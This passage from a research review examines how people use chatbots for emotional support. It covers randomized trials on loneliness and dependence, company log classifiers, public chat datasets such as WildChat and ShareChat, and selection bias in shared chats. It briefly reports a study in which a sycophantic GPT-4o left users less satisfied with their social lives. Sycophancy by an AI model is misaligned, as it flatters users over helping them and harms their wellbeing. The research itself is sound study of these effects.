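### Do people confide more as time goes on?

Phang and colleagues followed the heavy voice users for up to three months. For each person, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that each classifier flagged, then fitted a straight line through the daily values. A positive slope means the cue became more common in that person's conversations. They limited this analysis to people with at least 14 days of use, roughly the more active half of the group.

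Most people's slopes were flat or falling, and a few people's clearly rose, so continued use did not generally lead to more emotional conversations. But everyone entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use. If some were going through a bad week at the time, their later conversations would probably have become less emotional anyway. Some of the rising slopes must also be due to chance, because a single flag can move a person with three conversations a day from 0% to 33%. Phang and colleagues had no information about events in people's lives, so they could not tell whether ChatGPT or something like a divorce caused a real increase.

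Donated chats can cover a much longer period. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared each person's first three active months with their last three, which prevents newcomers from creating a false trend. They studied what people wanted from ChatGPT in general, such as information or a finished text, but the same design would work for emotional use. Only 530 people met the requirement of at least 30 conversations spread over at least a year. These people supplied 78% of the conversations in the collection, so its overall percentages mostly describe long-term users.

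### People who want to talk may choose voice

In a separate set of 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from October and November 2024, Phang and colleagues found that most affective cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. Speaking aloud may make people open up, or people who already want to talk about their feelings may prefer to speak.

The trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab could separate these explanations because it randomly assigned people to voice or text. People assigned to voice did not clearly show more affective cues than people assigned to text, and ChatGPT's own replies contained more of them in text than in either version of voice. The researchers gave one voice a more engaging personality, and it expressed more affection than the neutral one, but users did not clearly express more in return. Phang and colleagues conclude that people looking for an emotional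 exchange choose voice.

That is probably most of the explanation, but the trial was an imperfect test. Participants with voice mode could still type, nearly 70% of all participants had never used voice mode before, and many had to discuss a set topic. Voice might still matter to someone who chose it because they were lonely.

The finding also limits how far the main analysis generalises, because all 3 million of its conversations took place in voice. Suppose a cue appears in 5% of voice conversations and 1% of text conversations, and a tenth of all conversations use voice. The overall rate is then 1.4%, so applying the voice figure to all of ChatGPT would overstate the rate more than threefold.

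### What a more cheerful ending means

Anthropic's comparison of the feelings users express at the start and end of conversations is the closest thing to a measure of benefit in the company logs. It covers advice, coaching, counselling and companionship conversations with at least six user messages. Claude rated the feeling expressed in the user's first three messages and in the last three, on a scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive) in steps of 0.5.

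On average, conversations ended slightly more positively than they began. The most common result was no change, increases outweighed decreases, and large changes were rare. A small imbalance can produce an average like this. If 55 conversations in 100 stayed the same, 27 rose by one step and 18 fell by one, the average change would be +0.045.

The result is some evidence that Claude doesn't usually drive people into visible despair. It is much weaker evidence that they feel better, because people with a problem normally have to describe it first, which makes their early messages more negative. For example, a woman might begin with angry messages about her husband forgetting her birthday, then ask for help wording a text to him and write "thanks, that's perfect". Her score could rise from −0.5 to +0.5 even if she is as angry as before.

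Two other things push the score up. People often start writing when they feel worst, and many would have calmed down after half an hour of doing something else. People who find Claude irritating may also leave after two or three messages, and the measure excludes conversations that short. A useful check would be to run the same measure on conversations about practical problems, such as broken printers. If users' tone improved just as much there, the change would reflect how people ask for help rather than anything Claude does for their mood.

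### The 28-day trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the main account of the trial by OpenAI and MIT, in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics (such as reflecting on a treasured memory), practical topics (such as learning to budget) or anything they chose. Each of the nine resulting conditions had about 109 people.

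Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic (compulsive or unhealthy) use. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study. The results therefore describe people who were willing to continue, and those who found the conversations upsetting may have been more likely to drop out.

Phang and colleagues' 2025 summary reported differences between the conditions after adjusting for how long people had used ChatGPT.

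| Comparison | Who decided it? | Reported result in the 2025 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Voice instead of text | The researchers, at random | Less loneliness, dependence and problematic use, but long use of the neutral voice went with less contact with others and more problematic use |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | The researchers, at random | More loneliness, but less dependence and problematic use; the differences faded with longer use |
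| More time with ChatGPT | Each participant | More loneliness and less contact with others; the heaviest users also became more dependent and had more problematic use |

The revised paper by Fang and colleagues instead reports, as its main result, that no assigned condition had a significant effect and that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The first two rows of the table are therefore not reliable evidence that voice protects people or that personal topics make them lonelier.

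Adjusting for time spent can create differences that the conditions did not cause. The most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set task, so the condition may have affected how long people talked. Suppose the engaging voice leads people who aren't especially lonely to talk for ten hours, while only very lonely people type for that long. Comparing voice and text users who each spent ten hours would then make voice look good for loneliness, even if it had no effect. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text avoids this problem.

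Because people chose how much to use ChatGPT, we can't tell from the third row of the table whether long use harmed them or whether people who were already struggling used it more. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since people with less social contact at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). But longer use still predicted less contact at the end after Fang and colleagues adjusted for the starting level. That makes it less likely that low contact at the start explains the result, but something that happened during the study could still have affected both. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might see fewer friends and talk to ChatGPT more.

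The link is also fairly weak. Time spent with ChatGPT had a correlation of −0.217 with the change in social contact, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation between people.

Participants as a whole were less lonely after four weeks and also saw less of other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT contributed to either change. The time of year or filling in weekly questionnaires could have had the same effect. Phang and colleagues list the lack of a control group as something they would change.

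The trial could also have missed small effects. With about 327 people in each mode, a comparison between modes would reliably detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, or slightly less after adjusting for each person's starting score. Shi and colleagues, whose figures seem to come from the same trial, found that people with personal topics became more willing to talk to an AI about personal issues. The two findings are compatible because a person can come to prefer confiding in ChatGPT without becoming measurably lonelier within a month.

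### What later trials add

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting a fellow student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive chatbot, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Students felt less negative after talking to the chatbot than after writing in the journal. By the end, texting another student had reduced loneliness, but the chatbot had done no more for it than the journal had. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a 21-day trial with 183 people in which an AI companion did no better or worse than word games for loneliness and social health.

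Sam and the companion were built to be friendly, so the results of these trials may not apply well to someone who asks ChatGPT for advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied that situation more directly. In this study, 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The control group discussed their hobbies, and the others discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, which suggests that people count quite casual suggestions as advice.

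Talking about a problem lowered wellbeing for a short time, but the two groups no longer differed by the follow-up. The drop is a good reason to be careful with sentiment scores from logs, because a person can thank the chatbot and still feel worse for having discussed the problem. It doesn't necessarily mean the conversation was a mistake, since talking to a friend about a debt can be unpleasant too.

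Kirk and colleagues studied regular use by having 2,028 participants talk to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to emotional or political topics, and adjusted the model's internal activity to make it act warmer and more relationship-seeking, or more distant.

The warmer versions improved people's mood more than the distant ones did, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this effect shrank over the weeks. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after a month. People who discussed emotional topics ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics, a difference too small for most people to notice and well below what the OpenAI and MIT trial could have detected.

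Kirk and colleagues also recruited 1,506 people who had only one conversation and came back a month later. Compared with them, people who talked about emotions every weekday were no better or worse off, while those who talked about politics had improved a little. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may replace something more useful rather than do direct harm. This conclusion is tentative because they did not randomly assign people to one conversation or many.

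Participants grew more attached to the AI even as it appealed to them less. Each week, they felt sadder when their conversations ended and less understood by the AI. For every 23 people assigned to emotional rather than political topics, about one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues call this pattern a sign of dependency forming, but it describes only the direction of a person's ratings and is not a diagnosis.

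The largest trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o over three weeks, or to have no AI conversations as part of the study. People felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic and neutral versions, even though neither remembered earlier conversations. Kirk and colleagues found the opposite trend, possibly because the studies used different models and topics.

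Participants with the sycophantic version became less satisfied with their real social life than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people as before. The two groups did not differ in emotional wellbeing. Ibrahim and colleagues chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, which probably made sycophancy matter more than it would in a typical conversation. The satisfaction result also compares two kinds of chatbot, so it does not show that using a chatbot is worse than not using one.

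Memory of past conversations seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some versions of the chatbot had details about the user from a survey or from earlier conversations, and another had none. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot came mainly from repeated use, whether or not it had these details. Personalisation had no detectable effect on wellbeing in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people whose chatbot had personal details reported higher wellbeing at the follow-up than people whose chatbot did not.

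All of these trials were short. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) looked for effects over time by surveying the same users of companion chatbots twice. Among people still using chatbots, neither how intensely they had used them nor whether they had used them for companionship directly predicted later wellbeing, after controlling for earlier wellbeing. The study does argue for an indirect route, in which lasting companionship with AI goes with less human contact and therefore lower wellbeing. The analysis leaves out people who had stopped using the chatbots, some of whom may have felt much better or worse.

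Averages from a general population can also hide a serious effect on a few people. If the conversations lowered wellbeing by half a standard deviation for one participant in 25 and did nothing to the rest, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, too little for even the trial by Kirk and colleagues to detect. A large benefit for a few very isolated people would be just as hard to detect. The researchers who ran the student trial similarly note that students have plenty of company and that a chatbot might do more for isolated older people.

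### What the person would otherwise have done

Researchers can use a log with account identifiers to track how often someone returns, at what hours, and whether their messages sound sadder over time. They can also find explicit statements of dependence, such as a user writing that they can't get through the evening without the chatbot. But a person can rely heavily on a chatbot without saying so, and daily use can be a harmless habit.

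Wording is a poor guide even to how someone has felt recently. Sehgal and colleagues tried to predict from ChatGPT messages which users had scored 10 or more for depression. Given one person from each group, their best model identified the higher scorer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At its standard setting, it flagged about half of the users who had scored 10 or more, and about two-thirds of the users it flagged had scored below 10. If years of messages barely distinguish these groups, we can't infer much about lasting mood from a change in tone over half an hour.

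Logs also don't show what people would have done without the chatbot. Sehgal and colleagues couldn't tell from their data whether people use ChatGPT instead of human support or alongside it. Someone who writes to a chatbot at two in the morning might otherwise have phoned a sister, written in a diary or lain awake, and the log would look the same in each case. In the student trial, two weeks with the same chatbot was about as good for loneliness as keeping a journal and worse than texting a stranger, which suggests that whether it helps depends on which of these it replaces.

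## What do publicly shared chats contain?

In some publicly shared chats, people write about loneliness, jealousy and depression, though many more chats are about code, stories and homework. A chat becomes public when its user posts it, when someone finds a share link the user made, or when it takes place on a free chatbot that publishes its logs. Researchers have mostly used these chats to study privacy, compare chatbots or train models, so their studies show what emotional conversations look like better than how common they are.

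### Posted chats and free chatbots

ShareGPT was a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes how researchers downloaded these conversations through the site's public interface to train a model called Vicuna. A widely used version of the dataset has 94,145 conversations, with over 92% of turns in English. The users chose to share their chats but had not agreed to take part in research.

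*WildChat* contains conversations with two chatbots that Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put online, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Anyone could use them for free without an account. Before sending a first message, users had to accept an agreement about collecting and sharing their data, then confirm in a pop-up window that the researchers could publish it. The first full release has just over a million conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, dated April 2023 to May 2024. About 22% of the addresses were in the United States, 16% in Russia and 10% in China. The chatbots were on Hugging Face, a site for people who build AI models, so the researchers think most users probably had some connection with the IT world. Others came through links on Reddit.

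A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and has about 3.2 million public conversations. The number of conversations per day rises enormously towards the end, and much of that traffic does not look like people chatting. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* therefore used only conversations from before September 2024. An emotional share calculated from the whole release would include the extra traffic in its denominator.

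*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is a public collection of one million conversations from a free site for comparing language models. Visitors could talk to one model, or send the same message to two and compare the answers. They agreed to the release by accepting the site's terms of use. The conversations took place from April to August 2023 and come from about 210,000 IP addresses. About half are with one version of Vicuna, the site's default model, and only about 1.5% are with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so the collection offers little evidence of how people talk to ChatGPT.

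Zhao and colleagues deleted personal details and kept the conversation, whereas Zheng and colleagues tried to delete every conversation that contained any. Someone explaining a family quarrel is likely to name people, so deleting whole conversations probably loses more of the emotional ones.

*The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) combines WildChat and several other collections with chats that people contribute through a browser plugin. The collection had over 2.3 million conversations when it was released. Finding the same pattern in both ShareLM and WildChat is weak confirmation, because they have many chats in common.

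### Share links, search engines and an archive

ChatGPT users can turn a conversation into a web page and send someone the link. For a time in 2025, they could also let search engines list the page. According to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*, users had to choose a chat to share and then tick a box. OpenAI had at one point told users on its website that shared links were not meant to appear in search results.

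OpenAI removed the option to make shared ChatGPT conversations discoverable on Google after Fast Company reported that thousands had appeared there. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the feature created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things" (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). Some users may have ticked the box thinking this was necessary to send the chat to a friend. The chats did not directly identify their users, but several contained details that could help someone work out who they were. Fortune (2025) reports that Google listed more than 4,500 of the chats, some highly personal, and that conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, also appeared there.

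Yan, Nguyen and colleagues built *ShareChat* by searching the Internet Archive, a public library of saved web pages, for addresses that matched the pattern of a share link, then using a program to copy the conversation from each page. The dataset contains 142,808 conversations. Of these, 102,740 are with ChatGPT, more than twenty times the number that Fortune reported on Google. The others are with Perplexity (17,305), Grok (14,415), Gemini (7,402) and Claude (946). People often post share links on X, Reddit or Discord, which is presumably how many of them reached the archive. Links sent privately are less likely to be there.

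| Collection | How the chats became public | What users had agreed to | Conversations | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Users posted them on a website | Showing the chat to others | 94,145 | Downloaded by 2023 |
| WildChat | A free chatbot service logged them | Two requests for consent to collection and publication | Just over 1 million, later about 3.2 million | From spring 2023 to May 2024, later extended to July 2025 |
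| LMSYS-Chat-1M | A model comparison site logged them | Terms of use that allowed release | 1 million | April to August 2023 |
| *ShareChat* | Researchers found share links in an archive | Making a link that others could open | 142,808 | April 2023 to October 2025 |

### What people write about

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) studied what people reveal to chatbots. It used GPT-4 to label 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, one per IP address, with the user's task and any sensitive topics. Two of the topics were personal relationships, and emotions and mental health.

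One user wrote, "hi i'm feeling lonely, my parents are going through a divorce right now". Another said their girlfriend had posted a video of herself with a boy, set to a love song. The user had stopped texting her and asked the chatbot, "am i in the wrong". These messages resemble the requests for company and for a verdict that Anthropic found in Claude's logs. (The researchers changed names and some other details in the shared chats.)

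A third user wanted a letter apologizing to a friend for being rude to him and stealing his things in the video game Minecraft. The researchers give this as an example of the topic "hobbies and habits". The request reveals a hobby, which matters in a study of privacy, but someone studying emotional use would care more about the damaged friendship. Personal relationships also came up often when people wanted help writing a message, so counting only conversations labelled as personal advice would miss many conversations about relationships.

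Mireshghallah and colleagues filtered their sample in ways that make it unsuitable for measuring how common emotional conversations are. They dropped any conversation in which the user typed fewer than 20 characters in total, so someone who wrote only "i feel so alone" would not appear. To remove repeated prompts, they also dropped conversations that began with the same 20 characters as another. This would remove at least one of two conversations that both opened with "I am feeling very sad", while long requests for code are much less likely to match by accident.

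They then had people check 20 conversations that GPT-4 had assigned to each label, and discarded any label that was right less than 70% of the time. The discarded labels include "general chitchat" and "quoted emails and messages". Chats for company could easily fall under the first, and pasted texts from a partner under the second. The remaining topic labels were right 87% of the time on average, but this check could not reveal emotional conversations that GPT-4 had missed.

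The study also used a program to search for personal information. The program flagged over 70% of the conversations, but mostly for names of people and organisations, many of them probably characters in stories. It also wrongly flagged pieces of code as web addresses. It would flag nothing in the message about the divorce, which names nobody. The amount of personal information in a chat is therefore a poor measure of how much someone has confided.

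Much of WildChat is fiction. Writing stories was the most common task in a sample that didn't limit each address to one conversation. With that limit, explanations were the most common, so a small number of very active people must have requested most of the stories. Many of the stories were sexual. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that the service required no login and lacked the usual usage limits, which would suit someone who wanted to write a lot in private. Anthropic's 2025 rules would keep sexual roleplay but remove non-interactive stories, which could considerably change the share of WildChat counted as emotional.

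In 2024, Jeremy Merrill and Rachel Lerman of the Washington Post sorted a random sample of 458 WildChat queries into categories. Willison's *What do people really ask chatbots?* lists their main results: 21% creative writing and roleplay, 18% homework, 17% searches and other questions, 15% work and 7% coding. The remaining 22% could include queries about personal troubles, and some of the roleplay or searches may also involve them.

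Zheng and colleagues used a program to group the messages from 100,000 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M into 20 topics, and most of the messages were about coding and software. They describe the rest as unsafe content and typical uses such as general knowledge, business and writing. But with only 20 groups, each holds 5% of the messages on average, so a subject that made up 2% might well be included in a larger group and not be visible. They also left out messages shorter than 32 characters.

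### Signs of self-harm

Both research teams ran OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags several kinds of harmful content, on their collections. It flagged 863 conversations for self-harm in LMSYS-Chat-1M, or about one in 1,200. In WildChat it flagged 0.05% of turns, and in ShareGPT the figure rounded to zero. People who post their chats publicly may well avoid posting one about hurting themselves.

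OpenAI's estimate for suicidal thoughts or intent on ChatGPT was also 0.05% of messages, but the match with WildChat is probably a coincidence. The moderation tool flags content about self-harm, which can include a scene in a novel or a user testing whether the model will refuse. It also missed many potentially harmful conversations that Zheng and colleagues found. Researchers would have to read the flagged conversations to learn how many came from people in danger, which they can do with a public collection.

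### What people choose to show others

Yan and colleagues classified the messages in *ShareChat* using the same 24 topics as OpenAI's 2025 study, one of which is relationships and personal reflection, but they report results only for broad groups of topics. The "self-expression" group, which combines that topic with small talk and roleplay, made up 1.2% of messages to Perplexity, a chatbot people mainly use for search.

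The ChatGPT figures suggest that people share some kinds of conversation more readily than others. Seeking information accounted for 34.2% of messages in the shared ChatGPT conversations and writing for 10.6%. In OpenAI's data, seeking information reached only 24% by mid-2025, and writing was still at 21.4% in September 2026. Yan and colleagues used a smaller model to classify messages, which explains part of the difference. People are also plausibly more likely to share an interesting answer than an edited cover letter.

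Emotional conversations could be underrepresented or overrepresented among publicly shared chats. Someone might be too embarrassed to share one, or might share it because ChatGPT's reply moved them or seemed absurd.

### People who asked for comfort

Of the 322 support-seeking conversations that Zhan and colleagues kept, 253 came from WildChat and the rest from SENSE-7. Even if only 100,000 of WildChat's conversations were in English and long enough to qualify, the 253 would be about 0.25% of them, less than a tenth of the 2.9% that Anthropic classified as affective on Claude. The filter explains much of the gap, because it selected only users who asked for comfort or for someone to talk to in their opening messages. It might have excluded the user who asked whether they were in the wrong about their girlfriend.

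These conversations are more useful for seeing how chatbots respond. Zhan and colleagues trained a program to recognise ten things a supportive reply can do, such as validating a feeling, asking a question or giving advice. They applied it to 1,719 replies from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and to 315 replies from people supporting one another in a separate study.

Depending on the model, 64–89% of the chatbots' replies gave advice and 63–80% gave information. Only 25–34% asked a question, compared with 42% of the human replies. The chatbots repeated an approach from one reply to the next 50–56% of the time, compared with 27% for people. Someone who wrote "I just need to vent" could therefore expect a series of suggestions. This supports the worry that a classifier based on what the chatbot provided will count people as seeking advice when they wanted to be heard.

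The models are old, and newer ones may do better. The people in the comparison also had different conversations in a different setting, so differences in topic may explain some of the gap.

It is less clear whether users minded the repetition. In SENSE-7, which includes user ratings, people whose chatbot repeated its approach more were less willing to use it again (a correlation of −0.29). But this was the only clear result among eight comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real relationships, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about one in eight.

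### Reading the whole exchange

A company summary might describe the message about the girlfriend as "The user asked for advice about a conflict with a partner." That would be accurate, but it would leave out that the user had already stopped replying to her and had asked whether they were in the wrong rather than what to do next. Both details help a reader judge whether the user wanted advice, a verdict or reassurance.

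The full text of a chat also shows what a label leaves out. One WildChat user asked, "is it wrong to feel depressed?" and in the next message asked for code for a web page that splits a bill. Zhao and colleagues use this example to illustrate how often people change the subject. A label based on the last message would class the conversation as programming, but the single-yes rule would class it as emotional. The user may have been depressed or may have been testing the chatbot with whatever came to mind, and even the full text does not show which.

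Some collections include more than the text. WildChat gives the user's country and state, so a researcher can estimate the user's local time and check whether people confide more at night. *ShareChat* has no locations, but for ChatGPT and Grok it records when each message was sent, which shows whether someone replied within seconds or came back the next day. For Grok and Claude, it also preserves any reasoning the chatbot displayed before its answer. Researchers could use this to look for cases where a model's reasoning mentioned a user's distress but its reply did not.

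*WildVis* (2024) describes a free website where anyone can search WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. An early version of the site had visitors from 962 internet addresses in two months. Readers who are sceptical of a published study can look up similar conversations and decide whether they would have labelled them the same way.

Researchers could also use public chats to compare definitions of emotional conversation. Anthropic, OpenAI and others have published the questions they give their classifiers, and all of these could be run on the same 10,000 WildChat conversations. If one definition found 1% and another 6%, the difference could not come from the users, the chatbot or the year. The test would show how much of the disagreement between the published figures could come from definitions alone, though it would not give the overall emotional share for ChatGPT or Claude.

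Studies of these collections are hard to repeat exactly because the collections change. Mireshghallah and colleagues told WildChat's creators about the sensitive details they had found, and the creators took steps to remove them, so a newer copy may lack text that earlier researchers read. The paper on *ShareChat* describes 142,808 conversations, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) used a version downloaded in August 2026 that had been filtered by language and contained 129,584. Two teams could therefore run the same prompt on ShareChat and get different answers if they used different releases.

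## Why can shared chats mislead, and what evidence can check them?

Shared chats can mislead because researchers see only those that a user made public and that someone later found and kept. Emotional chats may be more or less likely than others to be shared and kept, and nobody has measured the difference. People still draw conclusions about all users from such chats. According to Slashdot, a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 shared ChatGPT conversations, published in November 2025, found that people overwhelmingly wanted advice and company from the chatbot rather than help with productivity. Donated chat histories, surveys linked to logs and outside access to company data can help test such claims, though they have their own biases.

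### How a private chat becomes data

Suppose Omar asks ChatGPT to help him write a eulogy for his father, and ends up describing an argument the two of them never settled. Researchers will see this chat only if it passes several filters.

Omar's chat becomes public only if he shares it. Shame may stop him, because the chat shows him at his worst and his family might recognise the story. But if ChatGPT's reply moves him, he may want to show it to people, whereas he would have no such reason to share a chat about reformatting a spreadsheet. Shame therefore lowers the proportion of public chats that are emotional, while the wish to show others a moving reply raises it. Both can also affect which emotional chats become public. Omar might post the chat about the funeral but keep one about his drinking private, so shared chats would overrepresent grief and underrepresent drinking.

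There is some indirect evidence that shame affects which chats people share. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages in *ShareChat* as harmful, compared with 6.05% in WildChat, whose users did not choose individual chats to publish. The *ShareChat* paper suggests that people share only what they consider appropriate. However, the rate was 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users did not choose individual chats either, so much of the difference between *ShareChat* and WildChat may come from who used each site and what for.

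Someone then has to find the link. For the Post's study, the online researcher Henk Van Ess compiled a list of links, and the newspaper downloaded 93,268 conversations from the Internet Archive, according to the methodology note reproduced in *chatgpt usage*. The archive probably won't have Omar's link if he texts it to his sister, but it might if he posts it on a forum about grief. Programmers also post links to useful answers, so this filter could raise or lower the proportion of emotional chats in the sample.

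A shared chat may also be missing from a dataset because the user later deleted its link. *ShareChat* found links in the archive but copied each conversation from its share page, so it would presumably have missed a chat whose link Omar had deleted. The Post downloaded the archive's own copies, which can remain after the original page is gone. If people delete links to emotional chats more often than links to other chats, deletion lowers the proportion of emotional chats more in *ShareChat* than in the Post's collection.

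Finally, researchers discard some of the chats they collect. The Post kept only English chats from June 2024 onward, about half of its collection. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with 1,039,785 WildChat conversations, of which 478,498 were in English. It then dropped those that WildChat had tagged as explicit, adversarial or unclassifiable, and sampled 100,000 from the rest. Dropping explicit chats removes sexual roleplay, and dropping unclassifiable ones could remove chats in which a lonely person wrote only a greeting such as "hi".

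Length filters probably raise the emotional share. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* used only exchanges in which the user wrote again after a reply. Ma and colleagues found that conversations about relationships and personal reflection tend to run longer than requests for translations or images, so more of them would pass this filter. An earlier Post article, *What do people really ask chatbots?*, looked at the first prompt each user submitted each day. By that method, Omar's chat would count as a request for a speech, and the argument with his father would be missed.

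### How far selection can move the share

A short formula shows how much all this could matter. Suppose a share p of all chats are emotional, and an emotional chat is k times as likely as any other to end up in front of a researcher. If the chance for an ordinary chat is s, the researcher sees a fraction ksp of all chats that are emotional and s(1 − p) that are not. The s cancels out, which leaves

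observed share = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

The next table uses a true share of 2%.

| k | What it means | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Emotional chats are a fifth as likely to be seen | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | Half as likely | 1.0% |
| 1 | Equally likely | 2.0% |
| 2 | Twice as likely | 3.9% |
| 5 | Five times as likely | 9.3% |
| 10 | Ten times as likely | 16.9% |

The effects of the filters multiply. Suppose emotional chats are half as likely as other chats to get a share link, three times as likely to appear where an archive finds them, 0.8 times as likely to survive deletion and 1.5 times as likely to pass a length filter. Then k is 0.5 × 3 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.8, and if 2% of all chats are emotional, about 3.5% of the final sample will be. Several strong filters can nearly cancel out, and a few weak ones can combine into a large bias.

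The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate how many of all chats are emotional from the share among those posted. If 10% of shared chats are emotional, then about 2% of all chats are emotional when k is 5, 10% when k is 1, and 18% when k is 0.5. All three values of k are plausible, and we can't tell from the shared chats alone which is right.

Sampling error is tiny by comparison. If people read 500 randomly chosen chats from a collection and find that 10% are emotional, the margin of error is about ±2.6 percentage points:

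1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 500) ≈ 0.026.

The Post reports a margin of error of ±4.36 percentage points for its 500 hand-labelled chats, which applies to shares near 50%, where the margin is widest. This margin covers only how well the 500 chats represent the full collection of 47,000, not how well the collection represents ChatGPT's users. Labelling all 47,000 chats would leave almost no sampling error but would not reduce the selection bias.

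About 10% of the chats in the Washington Post's sample seem to have been emotional. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from ChatGPT-5's review of the Post's article, which Pascal published in *Washington Post investigates 47,000 ChatGPT sessions*. OpenAI's figure for relationships and personal reflection was 1.9% of messages. If selection alone explained the gap, emotional chats would have to be about 5.7 times as likely to be shared as other chats.

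But the two figures also measure different things. The Post had an AI label 2,000 chats using methods from both of OpenAI's 2025 studies, one of which looks for signs of emotion and attachment in conversations on any subject. OpenAI's 1.9% is a share of messages, each assigned a single topic. If 7% of all ChatGPT conversations counted as emotional under the Post's definition, a k of only 1.5 would be enough to produce the Post's 10%. If 10% of all conversations did, there would be no selection bias to explain.

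### Do free chatbots avoid the problem?

WildChat's users did not choose which chats to share, but they knew that strangers might read everything they typed. Karnam and colleagues call this the observer effect, and it means shame could stop people from starting an emotional conversation at all. The *ShareChat* paper argues that its own collection avoids this effect because people decided to share only after their chats, and that researchers should use both kinds of collection together. Using both helps when their biases run in opposite directions. But shame could lower the proportion of emotional chats in both, and then their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

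The difference between ShareChat and WildChat does not measure the effect of choosing to share, either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, which compares them, notes that the two datasets also differ in users' locations, model versions and how they store replies.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compared WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot to test how well WildChat represents the way people use chatbots. WildChat's users looked most like Copilot's most active ones. Even its occasional users devoted 21.6% of their conversations to creative writing and 14.5% to programming, compared with 3.5% and 5.1% among occasional Copilot users. The Copilot data contained the full conversations of 11,905 people, sampled at random within groups that were active for the same number of days. In 2024, according to the Post, researchers considered WildChat's conversations largely representative.

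The gap was much smaller for two subjects closer to emotional use. Small talk made up 2.4% of occasional users' conversations on both services, and religion and philosophy about 1.5%. This is mild evidence that WildChat is roughly representative in some respects. But relationships was not one of the study's 30 subjects, so it can't show whether WildChat has too many or too few people confiding. Copilot is also an imperfect standard, because many people used it as a search engine.

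Automated traffic distorts the later WildChat release even more. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* counted a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations began with the same 500 characters, and 39% of the release met this definition. If none of those were emotional, an emotional share of 1% in the whole release would mean 1.6% among the rest. Ma and colleagues found that self-expression became more visible among Australian WildChat users in 2025, and they suggest that people broadened their use of ChatGPT as they got to know it. That may be right, but most of the templated traffic arrived after September 2024, so the trend could also reflect a change in who was using the service.

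### What a single chat leaves out

A reader of one shared chat can't tell whether the person was having a bad night or often talks to the chatbot this way. WildChat links conversations by IP address, but Karnam and colleagues found that nearly 95% of its users had only one conversation. Of more than 2.6 million users, 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

A shared link also leaves out the user's standing instructions and what ChatGPT has saved about them in memory, both of which may have shaped the replies. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory in the histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, describes ChatGPT as saving information it predicts will be useful in later conversations.

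Some chats are tests or performances. A person can invent a breakdown to see how ChatGPT responds, or coax it into declaring its love to get a funny screenshot. In other chats, a program writes part of the text. The most common template in WildChat, which accounts for 200,698 conversations, contains instructions for the model to act as an AI called Zexy in a video game's group chat, be conversational and add playful emoji. A classifier that looks for warmth in the chatbot's replies could find plenty in these conversations, but that warmth would come from the template's instructions.

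The chatbots in these collections are also out of date. Researchers can partly fix this by having a newer model answer the old messages. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations, and used the results to predict how often the models would misbehave in real use. The predictions were roughly right, which is encouraging for outside auditors, though recent private conversations from OpenAI gave better ones. But the users' messages were still written to older models, and someone who gave up on GPT-3.5 after one stiff reply might have told a warmer model much more.

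### Should researchers use these chats at all?

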